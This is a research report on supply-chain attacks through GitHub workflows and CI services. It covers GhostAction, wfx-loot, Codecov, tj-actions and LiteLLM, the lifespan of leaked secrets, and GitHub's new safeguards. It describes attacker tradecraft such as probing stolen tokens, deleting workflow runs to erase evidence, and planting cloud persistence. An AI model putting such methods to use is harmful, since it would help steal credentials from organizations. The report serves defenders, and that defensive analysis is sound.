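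The hold doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, and the attack succeeded in both. In some large organizations, the tool copied private code, switching among the tokens of several employees and automated accounts within minutes. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organization to list the contents of its AWS secrets store. Wiz didn't say where those credentials came from, according to The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026), so Gheist may not have been their source.

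GitHub's detection also missed some attacks on public projects. The same article cites GitGuardian's finding that a new GhostAction variant ran in public repositories until GitHub began blocking it on October 9.

Several groups seem to have used the same stolen accounts, some of which came from password-stealing malware and earlier supply-chain attacks. Fifty-seven of the accounts in Gheist's first phase had also been victims of Megalodon, a campaign that infected more than 5,500 repositories within six hours in May 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack*. In October, someone used 391 accounts from the wider pool to rename about 1,461 repositories to make them appear to offer pirated software. Attackers also used another 25 Gheist accounts to try to get free computing from GitHub's runners.

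### wfx-loot, November 2026

On November 10, 2026, an attacker began opening GitHub pull requests (proposed changes) titled "docs: dependency audit notes". The attacker used these harmless-looking requests to test whether a stolen token could write to the repository. In some repositories, the attacker then added a script of about 1,500 lines that collected build secrets, cloud keys and tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

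The security company Aikido counted 4,837 hijacked accounts and 61,764 tested repositories, an average of about 13 per account. It first reported that the script had run in at least 1,806 of the repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The next day, Bailey's *wfx-loot* (2026) gave Aikido's updated figure of 1,835, about 3% of the repositories tested.

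SafeDep, another security company, found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. Combined with Aikido's figures, this count suggests that the attacker added the script to about 13% of the tested repositories and that the script ran in about 23% of those. These percentages are rough because the two companies searched different periods and SafeDep examined only the default branches of public repositories.

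The attacker seems to have stopped after the first step in most of the tested repositories. StepSecurity says the attacker added the script only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup would let it run. Many of the other repositories were probably old personal projects with no automated builds, so they had no job to run the script and few secrets to steal. Where the attacker added the script, repository settings or the account's limited permissions often prevented it from running.

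GitHub's hold may also have stopped some runs, but it missed many, since Aikido's figures cover only public repositories. In 7,309 of the repositories SafeDep counted, the attacker added the script to an existing workflow. GitHub may find these edits harder to recognize than the new workflow files Gheist created.

A 3% success rate is still worthwhile for the attacker, because automated attempts take almost no effort. The number of victims may be much higher, because the script had settings for private repositories, which outside researchers can't see and the hold doesn't protect. A company can also be exposed through other people's accounts. Of Aikido's tested repositories, 10,431 (17%) didn't belong to the hijacked account, which had access as a collaborator or a member of an organization.

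StepSecurity counted more than 63,000 test pull requests by the morning of November 12. Aikido counted fewer, at least partly because it had stopped searching the day before, while the attack was continuing. StepSecurity also found that 173 of the pull requests, from 19 accounts, used tokens that GitHub had issued to an app made by the hosting company Fly.io, but it had no evidence of a breach at Fly.io.

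| Campaign | Hijacked accounts | Repositories tested or altered | Repositories where the stealer ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, September 2025 | 327 | 817 altered | No separate count; 3,325 secrets leaked |
| GhostAction, September 2026 | 373 users and organizations | 772 altered, public only | No separate count |
| GhostAction, from October 7, 2026 | More than 500, according to Socket | Tens of thousands altered | At least some; no total |
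| Gheist, September–October 2026 | More than 850 | More than 13,500 branches planted | None of the public ones checked; some private ones |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 tested; 8,093 altered, according to SafeDep | At least 1,835 |

Aikido and SafeDep counted each stage of wfx-loot. The figures for the other campaigns don't separate planting the workflow from running it, so they don't show that GhostAction stole secrets from tens of thousands of repositories, or that it had wfx-loot's 3% success rate.

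### Deleted runs and the evidence that remains

The wfx-loot attacker usually undid the malicious change within a minute, then deleted the workflow run and its logs. A developer who looked at the main branch afterward would have seen the same files as before.

Deleting a workflow run leaves a gap in the run numbers, because GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order and doesn't reuse a deleted run's number. If a list goes from run 41 to run 43 just after one of the attacker's commits, run 42 probably stole the job's secrets. The commits can survive too. StepSecurity retrieved more than 100 of them from GitHub, and about 90% of the test pull requests were still open on November 12. An open test pull request proves that someone hijacked the account, but not that the script ran.

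Companies can also consult records outside the repository. In private repositories hit by Gheist, GitHub's audit logs showed the runs finishing and the attackers' tool deleting them. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, showed the companies' own workflows running on the planted branches and logging in to AWS. A stolen GitHub token can't erase the AWS records, so a company that kept no GitHub logs can still use them, but only if its workflows log in to AWS.

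On November 9, GitHub (2026) announced that it had begun scanning the logs of finished runs for recognizable secrets. The scans probably wouldn't have caught either campaign, because Gheist encoded the secrets and wfx-loot sent them to outside servers or a Telegram chat.

With the logs gone, owners can't easily tell which secrets the attacker took. To keep the attacker out, they have to replace every secret the workflow could reach and revoke the token that made the commit. Even this may not be enough after wfx-loot, because its script could change an AWS role to accept logins from any AWS account. It could also set up Azure so that the compromised repository's workflows could still sign in after the owner replaced every secret. Owners have to find and remove those changes in each cloud account.

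## Which victims do attackers pursue after a mass theft of credentials?

An attacker who steals thousands of companies' credentials can try them all automatically, or search them for a few valuable targets. The public cases include both, sometimes within one attack. North Korean groups have been among the most selective, usually seeking cryptocurrency. But most of the evidence comes from victims who noticed a theft and announced it, so it is a poor guide to what intelligence services do.

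### What Codecov's customers lost

Investigators told Reuters that the Codecov hackers used automation to copy customers' credentials and get into hundreds of networks. One investigator said the hackers put "extra effort" into other makers of software development tools and into companies that serve many technology customers, such as IBM (Mayank Sharma's *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks*). Through such companies they could have reached thousands more networks (Infosecurity Magazine's *Codecov Supply Chain Attack May Hit Thousands*).

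This is the main evidence that Codecov's attacker sifted through the stolen credentials, and it comes from an unnamed source. IBM said it had found no altered code, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise was still checking, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Reuters* (2021).

The most valuable secret known to have leaked belonged to HashiCorp, a maker of cloud management tools. *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that HashiCorp's build jobs exposed the private key it used to sign the checksums of its releases. Its program Terraform automatically downloads add-ons and checks their signatures against that key. A thief could have signed a malicious add-on that passed the check, but would still have needed a way to deliver it. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had used the key or changed its software. An attacker trying to get into other companies should have wanted this key, so perhaps the thieves overlooked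 it or had no way to deliver a malicious add-on.

Most of the other confirmed victims lost source code. Twilio, whose service lets programs send texts and make calls, replaced its exposed credentials after Codecov's warning and at first found no abuse. On April 22, GitHub told Twilio that the attacker had already used an exposed token to copy some of Twilio's repositories. Twilio then found a small number of customers' email addresses in one of them (Twilio, 2021).

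Rapid7 had used the script on a single server that built internal tools. The attacker accessed some of the tools' source code, which contained internal credentials and security-alert data about some Rapid7 customers (Rapid7, 2021). According to Heimdal Security, the attacker also obtained a read-only copy of the source code of monday.com, an office software company.

The Japanese online marketplace Mercari announced in May 2021 that personal information had leaked. The intruder had access to its private repositories and other systems between April 13 and 18, and GitHub alerted the company on April 23. The exposed data included 17,085 records of payments to sellers, with bank account numbers, and details of 7,966 business contacts and 2,615 staff (*Japanese E-Commerce Platform Mercari Suffers Major Data Breach* (2021)). Codecov didn't warn customers until April 15, so the intruder was inside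 Mercari's systems before the company knew it had credentials to replace.

These companies had little in common except that they used Codecov. The attacker may have used whichever GitHub tokens worked. But GitHub discovered the copying at both Twilio and Mercari, so the known cases may also reflect what GitHub was able to detect. GitHub could not have seen the attacker use a stolen cloud key to copy a database.

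Few of the hundreds of Codecov victims that Reuters reported came forward. Almost a month after Codecov's disclosure, only HashiCorp, Twilio, Rapid7 and the cloud provider Confluent had publicly admitted being affected, according to The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code*. Mercari, monday.com and the cyber insurer Coalition bring the number to seven.

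### CircleCI's handful of reported intrusions

By the time CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into their other systems. The attacker may have wanted only a few of the stolen secrets, or most customers may have replaced theirs in time or failed to notice an intrusion.

Alerts from decoy keys suggest wider testing. The Stack (2023) reports that someone tried decoy Amazon keys that some customers had stored. These decoys, called canary tokens, open nothing but alert their owner when used. They look like any other cloud key, so the alerts show that somebody was testing keys, but not how many or why they chose those. CircleCI advised customers to search their GitHub logs for unexpected downloads of whole repositories, which suggests that the intruder wanted source code as well.

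HashiCorp was again among the customers that had to act. It replaced every secret stored in or connected to CircleCI, including the key that signs its Linux packages, and found no unauthorized access, according to its *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023).

CircleCI didn't name the attacker. More than a year after the theft, Microsoft analyst Matthew Kennedy attributed it to Jade Sleet, Microsoft's name for the North Korean group TraderTraitor, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *North Korea Threat Landscape Update* (January 2024). He said the group had used CircleCI and JumpCloud, which manages employees' logins and devices, to move into their customers' systems. He described Jade Sleet as stealing cryptocurrency on a huge scale, and such a group would have had little interest in most of CircleCI's customers. But neither company has identified the customers whose systems the attackers entered,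 so outsiders can't check whether those customers held cryptocurrency.

### Why the tj-actions attackers started with Coinbase

The clearest evidence that attackers chose a specific target comes from the tj-actions attack of March 2025. Before altering the changed-files action for everyone, the attackers made a version that worked only against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

On March 7, a Coinbase maintainer added a workflow to agentkit, a public toolkit that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions. The workflow used the v39 tag of changed-files. Omer Gil and colleagues found that a throwaway account copied agentkit and two other Coinbase projects five days later, then practiced creating and deleting tags, including v39. A second throwaway account prepared the malicious code. Gil told The Hacker News (2025) that this code ran only if the repository belonged to Coinbase and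 took only the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. The later version ran in any repository and printed all the secrets it found.

At 15:10 UTC on March 14, agentkit's workflow ran the code and gave the attackers a token that let them change the repository. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and the maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase said the attack had caused no damage to agentkit or its other assets. Gil and colleagues concluded that the attackers had been unable to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

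They don't explain exactly what stopped the attackers, but the short life of a GITHUB_TOKEN was probably important. Once the maintainer deleted the workflow, the attackers couldn't get another token the same way.

Twenty minutes after the deletion, the attackers pointed every changed-files tag to code that stole secrets from any project using the action. Gil suggested that they had realized Coinbase had detected them and, fearing they would lose access to the action, used it against as many projects as possible. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it, and the attackers may have planned a wider attack from the beginning.

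Gil "strongly" suspected that they hoped to steal cryptocurrency. A malicious release of agentkit could have reached developers whose programs handle it.

The attackers can't have planned this exact route to Coinbase from the start, because they stole the first SpotBugs token in December 2024, three months before agentkit began using changed-files. Gil and colleagues think the attackers may have gained access first, then watched the projects that depended on changed-files and chosen a victim when a valuable one appeared.

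Gil and colleagues couldn't tell whether the attackers had aimed similar code at other organizations. Code that does nothing outside its target's repositories gives other users no reason to investigate, so earlier attempts could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Attackers who take whatever works

Most of the largest campaigns of 2025 and 2026 showed no such preference. The GhostAction attacker added malicious workflows to repositories that had been inactive for a decade, and the wfx-loot attacker tested access to more than 61,000 repositories. Attackers also tested cloud keys stolen through LiteLLM. Security companies had tracked at least seven waves of TeamPCP's package attacks by May 2026, according to VentureBeat (2026), and one wave produced 639 malicious package versions.

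Attackers can profit from victims they didn't choose. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand after the attack on TanStack, though it probably wasn't the reason for that attack.

Breaches like these began well before the worms. In July 2020, a hacker stole customers' GitHub and GitLab tokens from Waydev, a company that analyzes programmers' work, and used them to enter the customers' internal networks. One of those customers was the digital bank Dave, according to The Record's *Codecov discloses 2.5-month-long supply chain attack*.

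The thief and the eventual intruder may also be different people. Kennedy described a criminal market in which access brokers break into companies and hand the access over to others. TeamPCP offered to buy valuable access from the people who entered its malware contest. A thief in such a market can steal indiscriminately and let buyers decide which companies are worth attacking, so a company whose secrets look worthless to the first thief may still face a more serious attacker later.

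Attackers can also use malware to select victims. In June 2026, attackers infected packages of Mastra AI, a toolkit for building AI agents. The malware searched each infected computer for any of 166 browser extensions that hold cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*. The attackers didn't need to know in advance which users had cryptocurrency.

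### North Korean groups and criminal gangs

North Korean hackers and criminal gangs both steal for money, but they organize the work differently. Kennedy said that North Korea's need for revenue has grown with international sanctions, and that its groups mostly handle everything themselves, from the break-in to converting stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Criminal groups, by his account, pass access to one another through a network of personal relationships. A state group trying to stay hidden would have little reason to hold a public malware contest, as TeamPCP did.

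The North Korean groups also differ in how they choose victims. Jade Sleet has often chosen its targets narrowly. In 2023, GitHub described a small campaign in which the group approached employees of technology companies through their personal accounts. Many of the targets worked in cryptocurrency or online gambling, and a few in cybersecurity (The Record's *Cyberattack on GitHub customers linked to North Korean hackers, Microsoft says*). In its 2025 attack on Safe, Jade Sleet targeted a single customer, Bybit.

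Another group, Sapphire Sleet, infects widely used software. Microsoft blames it for the Mastra attack and the hijacking of the Axios library, and Amazon has linked it to a surge in attacks on open-source packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Police and security companies attribute many of the other large package attacks of 2026 to TeamPCP, so Sapphire Sleet can account for only part of the increase.

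A group can also aim at a narrow set of targets and infect many others, so a company can lose secrets even if the attackers have no interest in it. North Korean hackers altered the installer of 3CX, a business phone program, apparently to reach financial trading companies. Risky Biz News reports that the hackers also infected government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

These groups want more than money. Microsoft's Greg Schloemer said on the podcast that nearly every North Korean group his team tracks now helps raise revenue, but he described one, Diamond Sleet, that has long targeted defense companies.

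### How often investigators name the attacker

Nobody has published a count for all such breaches. The three best-documented thefts from build jobs and build services are those at Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions. Microsoft's analysts named a culprit for the CircleCI theft, but nobody has publicly named one for the other two. CyberScoop compared the Codecov breach with that of SolarWinds, a US government contractor which Russia's foreign intelligence service hacked, but no government has publicly tied the Codecov breach to any state. The researchers who exposed GhostAction, Gheist and wfx-loot named the campaigns and traced the hijacked accounts, but these accounts belonged to victims, not the attackers.

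Attackers leave few clues to their identity. CircleCI's intruder connected through commercial data centers and VPN services, which hide a user's IP address. The tj-actions attackers used throwaway GitHub accounts that later disappeared.

Investigators often have to identify attackers by their habits and reused equipment. In the Axios case, Microsoft (2026) attributed both the library hijack and the servers controlling the malware to Sapphire Sleet. Such evidence can be strong when a company has watched a group for years, but outsiders usually can't check it. It is easier to gather on attackers who strike often, so a group that uses new servers for one careful operation has a better chance of staying anonymous.

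### The thefts that nobody announces

The known cases overrepresent thefts that victims can't miss or have to disclose. When thieves take cryptocurrency, the owner's balance falls and the transfer appears on a public ledger. Extortionists contact the victim to demand payment. An intelligence service can copy documents without removing anything or contacting the victim, and it loses its access if the victim finds out.

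The Chinese hacking campaign Cloud Hopper shows how long such operations can stay out of public view. Hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security broke into eight of the world's largest technology service providers to steal commercial secrets from their clients. The attacks began as early as 2014 (Morris, 2019). A US indictment described the campaign in December 2018 but named none of the companies. Reuters identified Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM at the time, and found at least six more providers in June 2019 (Carrier Management, 2019).

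The Cloud Hopper hackers broke into service providers to reach the providers' clients, as the Codecov attacker reportedly tried to do. Cloud Hopper shows that a state interested in trade secrets will spend years on this method, and that the public may learn the victims' names only long afterward, if at all. The shared method doesn't show that the two attacks are connected, because criminals have the same reason as states to attack suppliers.

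### What this means for an AI lab

An AI lab can't count on being overlooked among thousands of victims. Automated tools try credentials no matter who owns them. Stolen data also often includes repository addresses, machine names or email domains, which an attacker could search for the name of a lab. Even if the data doesn't include the lab's own secrets, it might include a supplier's, and the attacker who breached Codecov was reportedly especially interested in suppliers.

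Stolen credentials can remain a threat even after months without a visible attack. The tj-actions attackers waited three months before using their first stolen token, and during such a wait a credential can be passed or sold to someone else.

It is harder to say who would go after a lab's model weights. Laundered cryptocurrency can be spent almost anywhere, whereas weights are mainly useful to someone who can run the model, sell it or extort its owner. A government trying to catch up in AI would have an obvious reason to take them, though this is an inference from motives. None of the Codecov victims described here reported losing model weights, but most were ordinary software companies with no frontier models to steal.

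A lab also can't use these cases to estimate how likely it is to be singled out. Nobody outside the investigations knows how many companies' secrets the attackers obtained from Codecov or CircleCI, how many they tried to use, or how many victims never noticed. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab might not discover the theft, and a government that had stolen them would have strong reason to keep quiet.

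## How many exposed secrets still work weeks or years later?

Most working secrets that leak into public code keep working for years. In 2022, GitGuardian confirmed that a set of credentials in public GitHub repositories were valid. When it retested them in January 2026, more than 64% still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). When attackers collect secrets in bulk, a much smaller share is usable, often around a tenth, because they also pick up expired tokens and strings that never worked.

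Most of these figures come from GitGuardian and Truffle Security. Both sell tools for finding exposed secrets, so they benefit from alarming results.

### Secrets left in public code

GitGuardian had tested the same 2022 group a year earlier and found that nearly 70% still worked, so the share fell by only about six percentage points over the following year. The company doesn't say how many secrets were in the group or how many were of each kind. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* and some of GitGuardian's own headlines apply the earlier figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, but that figure covers only those GitGuardian had confirmed as valid.

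Secrets leaked more recently are slightly more likely to still work. A chart on GitGuardian's website shows that 66% of secrets leaked in 2023 were still valid, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. In fall 2025, Truffle Security found more than 22,000 live secrets on two other code-hosting sites, GitLab and Bitbucket, and reported them to users and service providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked, according to the company's *Leaked and Still Live*.

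These figures suggest that most owners who revoke a leaked secret do so within the first few months. Roughly a fifth of the secrets stop working within half a year, but nearly two-thirds still work after about four years. The comparison is rough because the secrets leaked in different years and on different sites.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study, tracked verified credentials exposed in web pages across nine snapshots of the web. The credentials stayed visible for an average of 12 months, and their number fell by only 10% in the first month. This supports the companies' finding that owners react slowly. But a website can remove a key from a page without revoking it, so the study doesn't show how long the keys kept working.

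Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories. All 543,699 credentials still worked when the company tested them in July 2026, and half had been public for more than 784 days. The company counted only working credentials, so these figures don't show what share of exposed credentials stay valid. The snapshot of the repositories was almost a year old, so it couldn't include recent leaks.

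### Why much of a stolen collection is useless

The best data on secrets that attackers actually stole comes from the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm. GitGuardian found that at least 11% of the distinct secrets the worm took from 6,943 infected machines still worked when tested, including 1,071 GitHub tokens.

The 11% and 64% figures aren't comparable, because the 11% is a share of everything the worm collected, while the 64% leaves out every secret that GitGuardian couldn't confirm in 2022. The 11% is also a minimum, because many secrets can't be tested from outside. A tester can check whether GitHub accepts a token, but usually can't try a password for a company's internal database. GitGuardian estimates that outsiders have no way to check about 46% of critical secrets.

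In other searches that counted every secret found, similar shares still worked. GitGuardian tested secrets in settings files that connect AI tools to other services, and in GitLab servers and Docker registries that companies had left open to the internet. It also looked for the private keys of GitHub Apps, which are programs that companies allow to act in their repositories. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 474 of 4,802 likely keys still worked.

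| Sample | Kinds of secret tested | Delay before the test | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in public GitHub code, confirmed valid in 2022 (GitGuardian) | No breakdown published | About four years | Over 64% |
| 22,000 live secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket (Truffle Security) | 289 kinds, including cloud keys and database logins | Six months | 80.9% |
| 33,185 secrets stolen by Shai-Hulud 2.0 (GitGuardian) | Many kinds, including GitHub and GitLab tokens | A few weeks at most | At least 11% |
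| 4,802 likely GitHub App keys (Mascellino) | One kind | Varied; one live key leaked in 2020 | 10% |
| 80,000 secrets on exposed GitLab servers and Docker registries (GitGuardian) | Cloud, code-hosting, database and other credentials | Unknown | 12% on GitLab, 15% in Docker images |
| 24,008 secrets in AI tools' settings files (GitGuardian) | API keys and database logins, among others | Tested when found | 8.8% |

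The share can be much lower when most of the secrets are temporary. After the tj-actions attack, which mostly exposed job tokens, GitGuardian could confirm only 1% of the exposed secrets as still working. But some npm tokens from the Nx leak still worked about three weeks later, when the first Shai-Hulud worm began to spread.

### An estimate for one breach

An attacker who steals 10,000 different secrets from build jobs and developers' computers can expect about 1,130 of them to work, if the share is the same as in the Shai-Hulud 2.0 data (3,760 of 33,185, or 11.3%).

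The share of exposed secrets that still work depends heavily on the kind of secret. In its study of exposed servers, GitGuardian found that 47% of the cloud credentials on GitLab and 60% of those in Docker images worked. The rates were 4% and 32% for databases and other data storage, and 2% and 40% for code-hosting tokens. GitGuardian attributes the higher rates in Docker images to their being closer to the systems that companies actually run. Almost no temporary job tokens would work once their jobs had ended.

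Owners can reduce these numbers by revoking credentials quickly. If they responded like the users in Truffle Security's sample, about 910 of the attacker's 1,130 live credentials would still work after six months. If they revoked nine out of ten immediately, 113 would still work. Owners affected by a well-publicized breach probably respond faster than people who left a key in an old public project, but nobody has published a comparable six-month test of secrets from such a breach.

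A company can make a similar estimate for its own machines from the Shai-Hulud 2.0 data, which contained roughly one live secret for every two infected machines. Secrets were spread unevenly, and 5% of the machines held more than 100 each.

### Why owners don't replace them

Many owners don't know that a secret has leaked, or don't act when someone tells them. GitGuardian emails programmers automatically when it finds a secret in their public code, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. In a separate project with Google, it sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys, and fewer than 10% responded.

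Sometimes nobody is responsible for the secret anymore. Most of the GitHub Apps with working leaked keys were installed in only one place, which suggests that somebody wrote them for a single internal task. The key for one testing tool, Crusher.dev, still worked in September 2026, although it had leaked in 2020 and nobody had maintained the tool for three years.

Other owners try to fix the leak but don't revoke the secret. Truffle Security found that in 33% of the repositories with live secrets, a developer had replaced the secret in the current file with a placeholder or a reference to a variable. The old version remained in the project's history, where anyone could read it. In 2.3% of cases the owner deleted the repository or made it private, which doesn't help if someone has already copied the key. The owner may also no longer be able to see which key to revoke.

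Owners who understand the problem may still hesitate to revoke a key, because revoking one that a live system uses can shut the system down. They first have to find every program that depends on the key. Each live secret in the Shai-Hulud 2.0 data appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and caches. Companies also copy secrets into container images and share them with suppliers. The developer who leaked a secret may not have permission to revoke it.

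CISA tells others to replace stolen credentials immediately, but in 2026 it struggled to replace its own exposed credentials quickly. A contractor had published dozens of its internal credentials, including administrator keys for three Amazon cloud servers, in a public GitHub repository. They remained there for almost six months, and nine automated alerts went unanswered. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) reports that after a journalist contacted CISA on May 15, the agency took more than 48 hours to invalidate the cloud keys and many of the other secrets. CISA blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to its partners' systems. Its incident response plan also didn't cover GitHub or other cloud services. CISA said its logs showed that nobody had used the credentials outside its own systems.

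Attackers have also tried to make it dangerous to revoke stolen secrets. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* warns that malware in the TanStack packages may check regularly whether a stolen GitHub token still works and wipe the owner's computer if it doesn't. A cautious owner would have to clean or disconnect the computer before revoking the token, which would give the thief more time to use it.

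### LiteLLM: exposed in May, used in October

LiteLLM, which was compromised in March 2026, exposed another secret on May 27, when somebody added a settings file to one of its public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents.

LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). On October 10, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

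The platform held a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. That task needed only limited access, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and nobody had restricted it, so the attacker could control every repository in the organization.

Within minutes the attacker ran workflows on temporary branches to steal two engineers' GitHub tokens, then deleted the runs. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before* (Zanki, 2026) reports that researchers at Socket also found traces of these workflows. The attacker didn't publish anything for another 11 days. If LiteLLM had noticed the runs and revoked the tokens in that time, it could probably have prevented the malicious release.

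Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. On October 21 the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

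Version 1.107.0, which contained credential-stealing malware, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. LiteLLM took another hour to remove or replace the affected Docker images.

By then the malicious package had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures that Martin reports. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this resembled "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. By October 26 no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

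LiteLLM had more than four months to revoke its key, but its users had only a few hours to replace theirs. Even a company that started replacing its keys as soon as it read the first public warning might not have finished in time.

### CrowdSec: a former employee's token

CrowdSec, a French security company, lost its private code through the GitHub account of an employee who had just left. The company was about to close the account but had let him keep access so he could finish some work. CrowdSec believes his laptop was infected in the TanStack attack of May 11, 2026.

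On May 22 an attacker used a GitHub token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy* (2026). CrowdSec removed the account from its GitHub organization three days later, still unaware of the theft. The company had already ended his access to its other systems, which probably limited the damage, since it found no sign that the attacker had entered its servers or databases.

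CrowdSec learned of the leak only on September 16, when the code appeared on an online forum. The next day, CrowdSec (2026) said that no client data or names had leaked, but it corrected this in a fuller report on September 18. The repositories had contained the email addresses of 83 users, and the names, email addresses and investment details of 51 potential investors.

The copied code also contained secrets. CrowdSec said most of them had already been replaced or couldn't be used from the internet, but one AWS credential still worked. Someone tried it on August 17, almost three months after the copying and a month before the code became public. The credential could only send messages to one channel of a notification service, so the attempt achieved nothing. If it had given access to a customer database, closing the employee's account in May wouldn't have prevented a second theft in August.

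Removing the account stopped the attacker from using it to reach the private repositories, but the company removed it three days too late. The token no longer existed when CrowdSec began to investigate, and it had left no trace in the GitHub logs that the company could check. GitHub's support staff had to reconstruct the token's history.

### Permanent secrets and short-lived credentials

The private key of a GitHub App works until someone deletes it, and its holder can keep requesting new access tokens. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had such a key in a public repository from April 2025. GitGuardian reported it on September 4, 2026, and it stopped working two weeks later. A token that expired after an hour would have become useless even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

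An attacker can evidently find and use a credential exposed on GitHub before it expires, even if it lasts only an hour. Truffle Security put decoy AWS keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. People or automated scanners used the GitHub key 43 times in the first hour and the GitLab key twice, though some of them may have been researchers. Nobody used the Bitbucket key in the first 48 hours. Truffle Security also built an automatic check that revoked an exposed GitHub token 12 seconds after it was published, but many services don't let outside programs revoke their keys.

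Short-lived credentials also offer less protection if someone with a permanent key can create more of them. LiteLLM could have given its agents a new GitHub token for each task, limited to one repository. The attacker with the master key might then have been able to request such tokens for as long as the key worked, but the tokens wouldn't have given control of the whole organization, so the limit on access would have mattered more than the expiry.

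In November, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and switched to "keyless" signing, in which the release process proves its identity each time and receives a temporary key (LiteLLM, 2026). This leaves no permanent signing key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the release process, which signed the malicious version.

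## Which of these attacks would GitHub's new safeguards have stopped?

No single safeguard would have stopped most of these attacks. GitHub's rule that workflows must pin their actions would have protected users of tj-actions and some users of Trivy. GitHub's changes to risky workflows would probably have blocked an early step of the tj-actions, Nx, Trivy and TanStack attacks. None of the new safeguards would have prevented the thefts at Codecov and CircleCI. Many of the strongest safeguards protect only the companies and projects that turn them on.

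### The pinning rule, the block list and lockfiles

In August 2025, GitHub added a setting that makes a workflow fail if it names an action by anything other than a full commit hash. The setting is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for a repository, an organization or an enterprise. Once it is on, a job that calls `actions/checkout@v4` stops with an error until a developer replaces "v4" with a hash.

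GitHub released a block list at the same time. An administrator can block an action, or one version of it, by entering its name with an exclamation mark in front. Workflows then can't run it, even if another rule allows it.

A block list is useful only after someone has discovered an attack, but it would have helped in the tj-actions case because StepSecurity confirmed the attack many hours before GitHub took the action offline. A company that heard the news quickly could have blocked the action and avoided most of the danger without finding every workflow that used it.

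Lockfiles, which became generally available in October 2026, pin nested dependencies. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that those actions call (GitHub, 2026). The workflow can keep its readable tags, but the runner uses the recorded commits even if someone moves the tags. Teams can add lockfiles one workflow at a time, and administrators can require them.

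A lockfile could have protected the tj-actions project itself. Its build job ran reviewdog's malicious code through another action, so the project's bot token could have been stolen even if the project had pinned every action in its own workflow. A lockfile made before the attack would have kept the job using reviewdog's clean commit.

### Immutable releases

Immutable releases let an action's owner protect everyone who uses it, not just those who pin it. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) announced the feature on October 28, after a two-month preview. Once the owner turns it on for a repository or organization, nobody can move or delete a new release's tag or change its files. Older releases can still be changed unless the owner republishes them.

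GitHub also blocks some ways around release immutability. An owner can delete an immutable release but can't reuse its tag name. GitHub says this holds even if someone deletes the repository and creates another with the same name.

Immutable releases don't fit the way many people use actions. Action authors often offer a short tag such as "v1" and move it to each new release in that series, so the tag can't be immutable. Houwing (2026), in *What should @v1 mean?*, points out that authors must still keep such a tag consistent with the immutable releases themselves. An attacker who takes over the repository can still move "v1", and only users who named an exact version are safe.

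Moving tags, which projects reuse for successive versions, have also slowed adoption of immutable releases. GoReleaser, a tool for publishing software, switched only in April 2026. It had been reusing one "nightly" tag for its daily test versions, and GitHub's setting covers all of a project's releases or none, so GoReleaser first had to give each of those versions its own tag (caarlos0, 2026, *Moving to Immutable Releases*).

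An attacker with enough access can also publish a malicious release and lock it. The "Immutable" badge beside Trivy's altered tags may have made them look more trustworthy than they were.

### npm's publishing tokens

Publishing tokens for npm used to last indefinitely. Under GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new tokens expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared 19 days after the Nx leak that supplied some of its tokens, so seven-day tokens would have expired by then, but 90-day tokens could still have worked.

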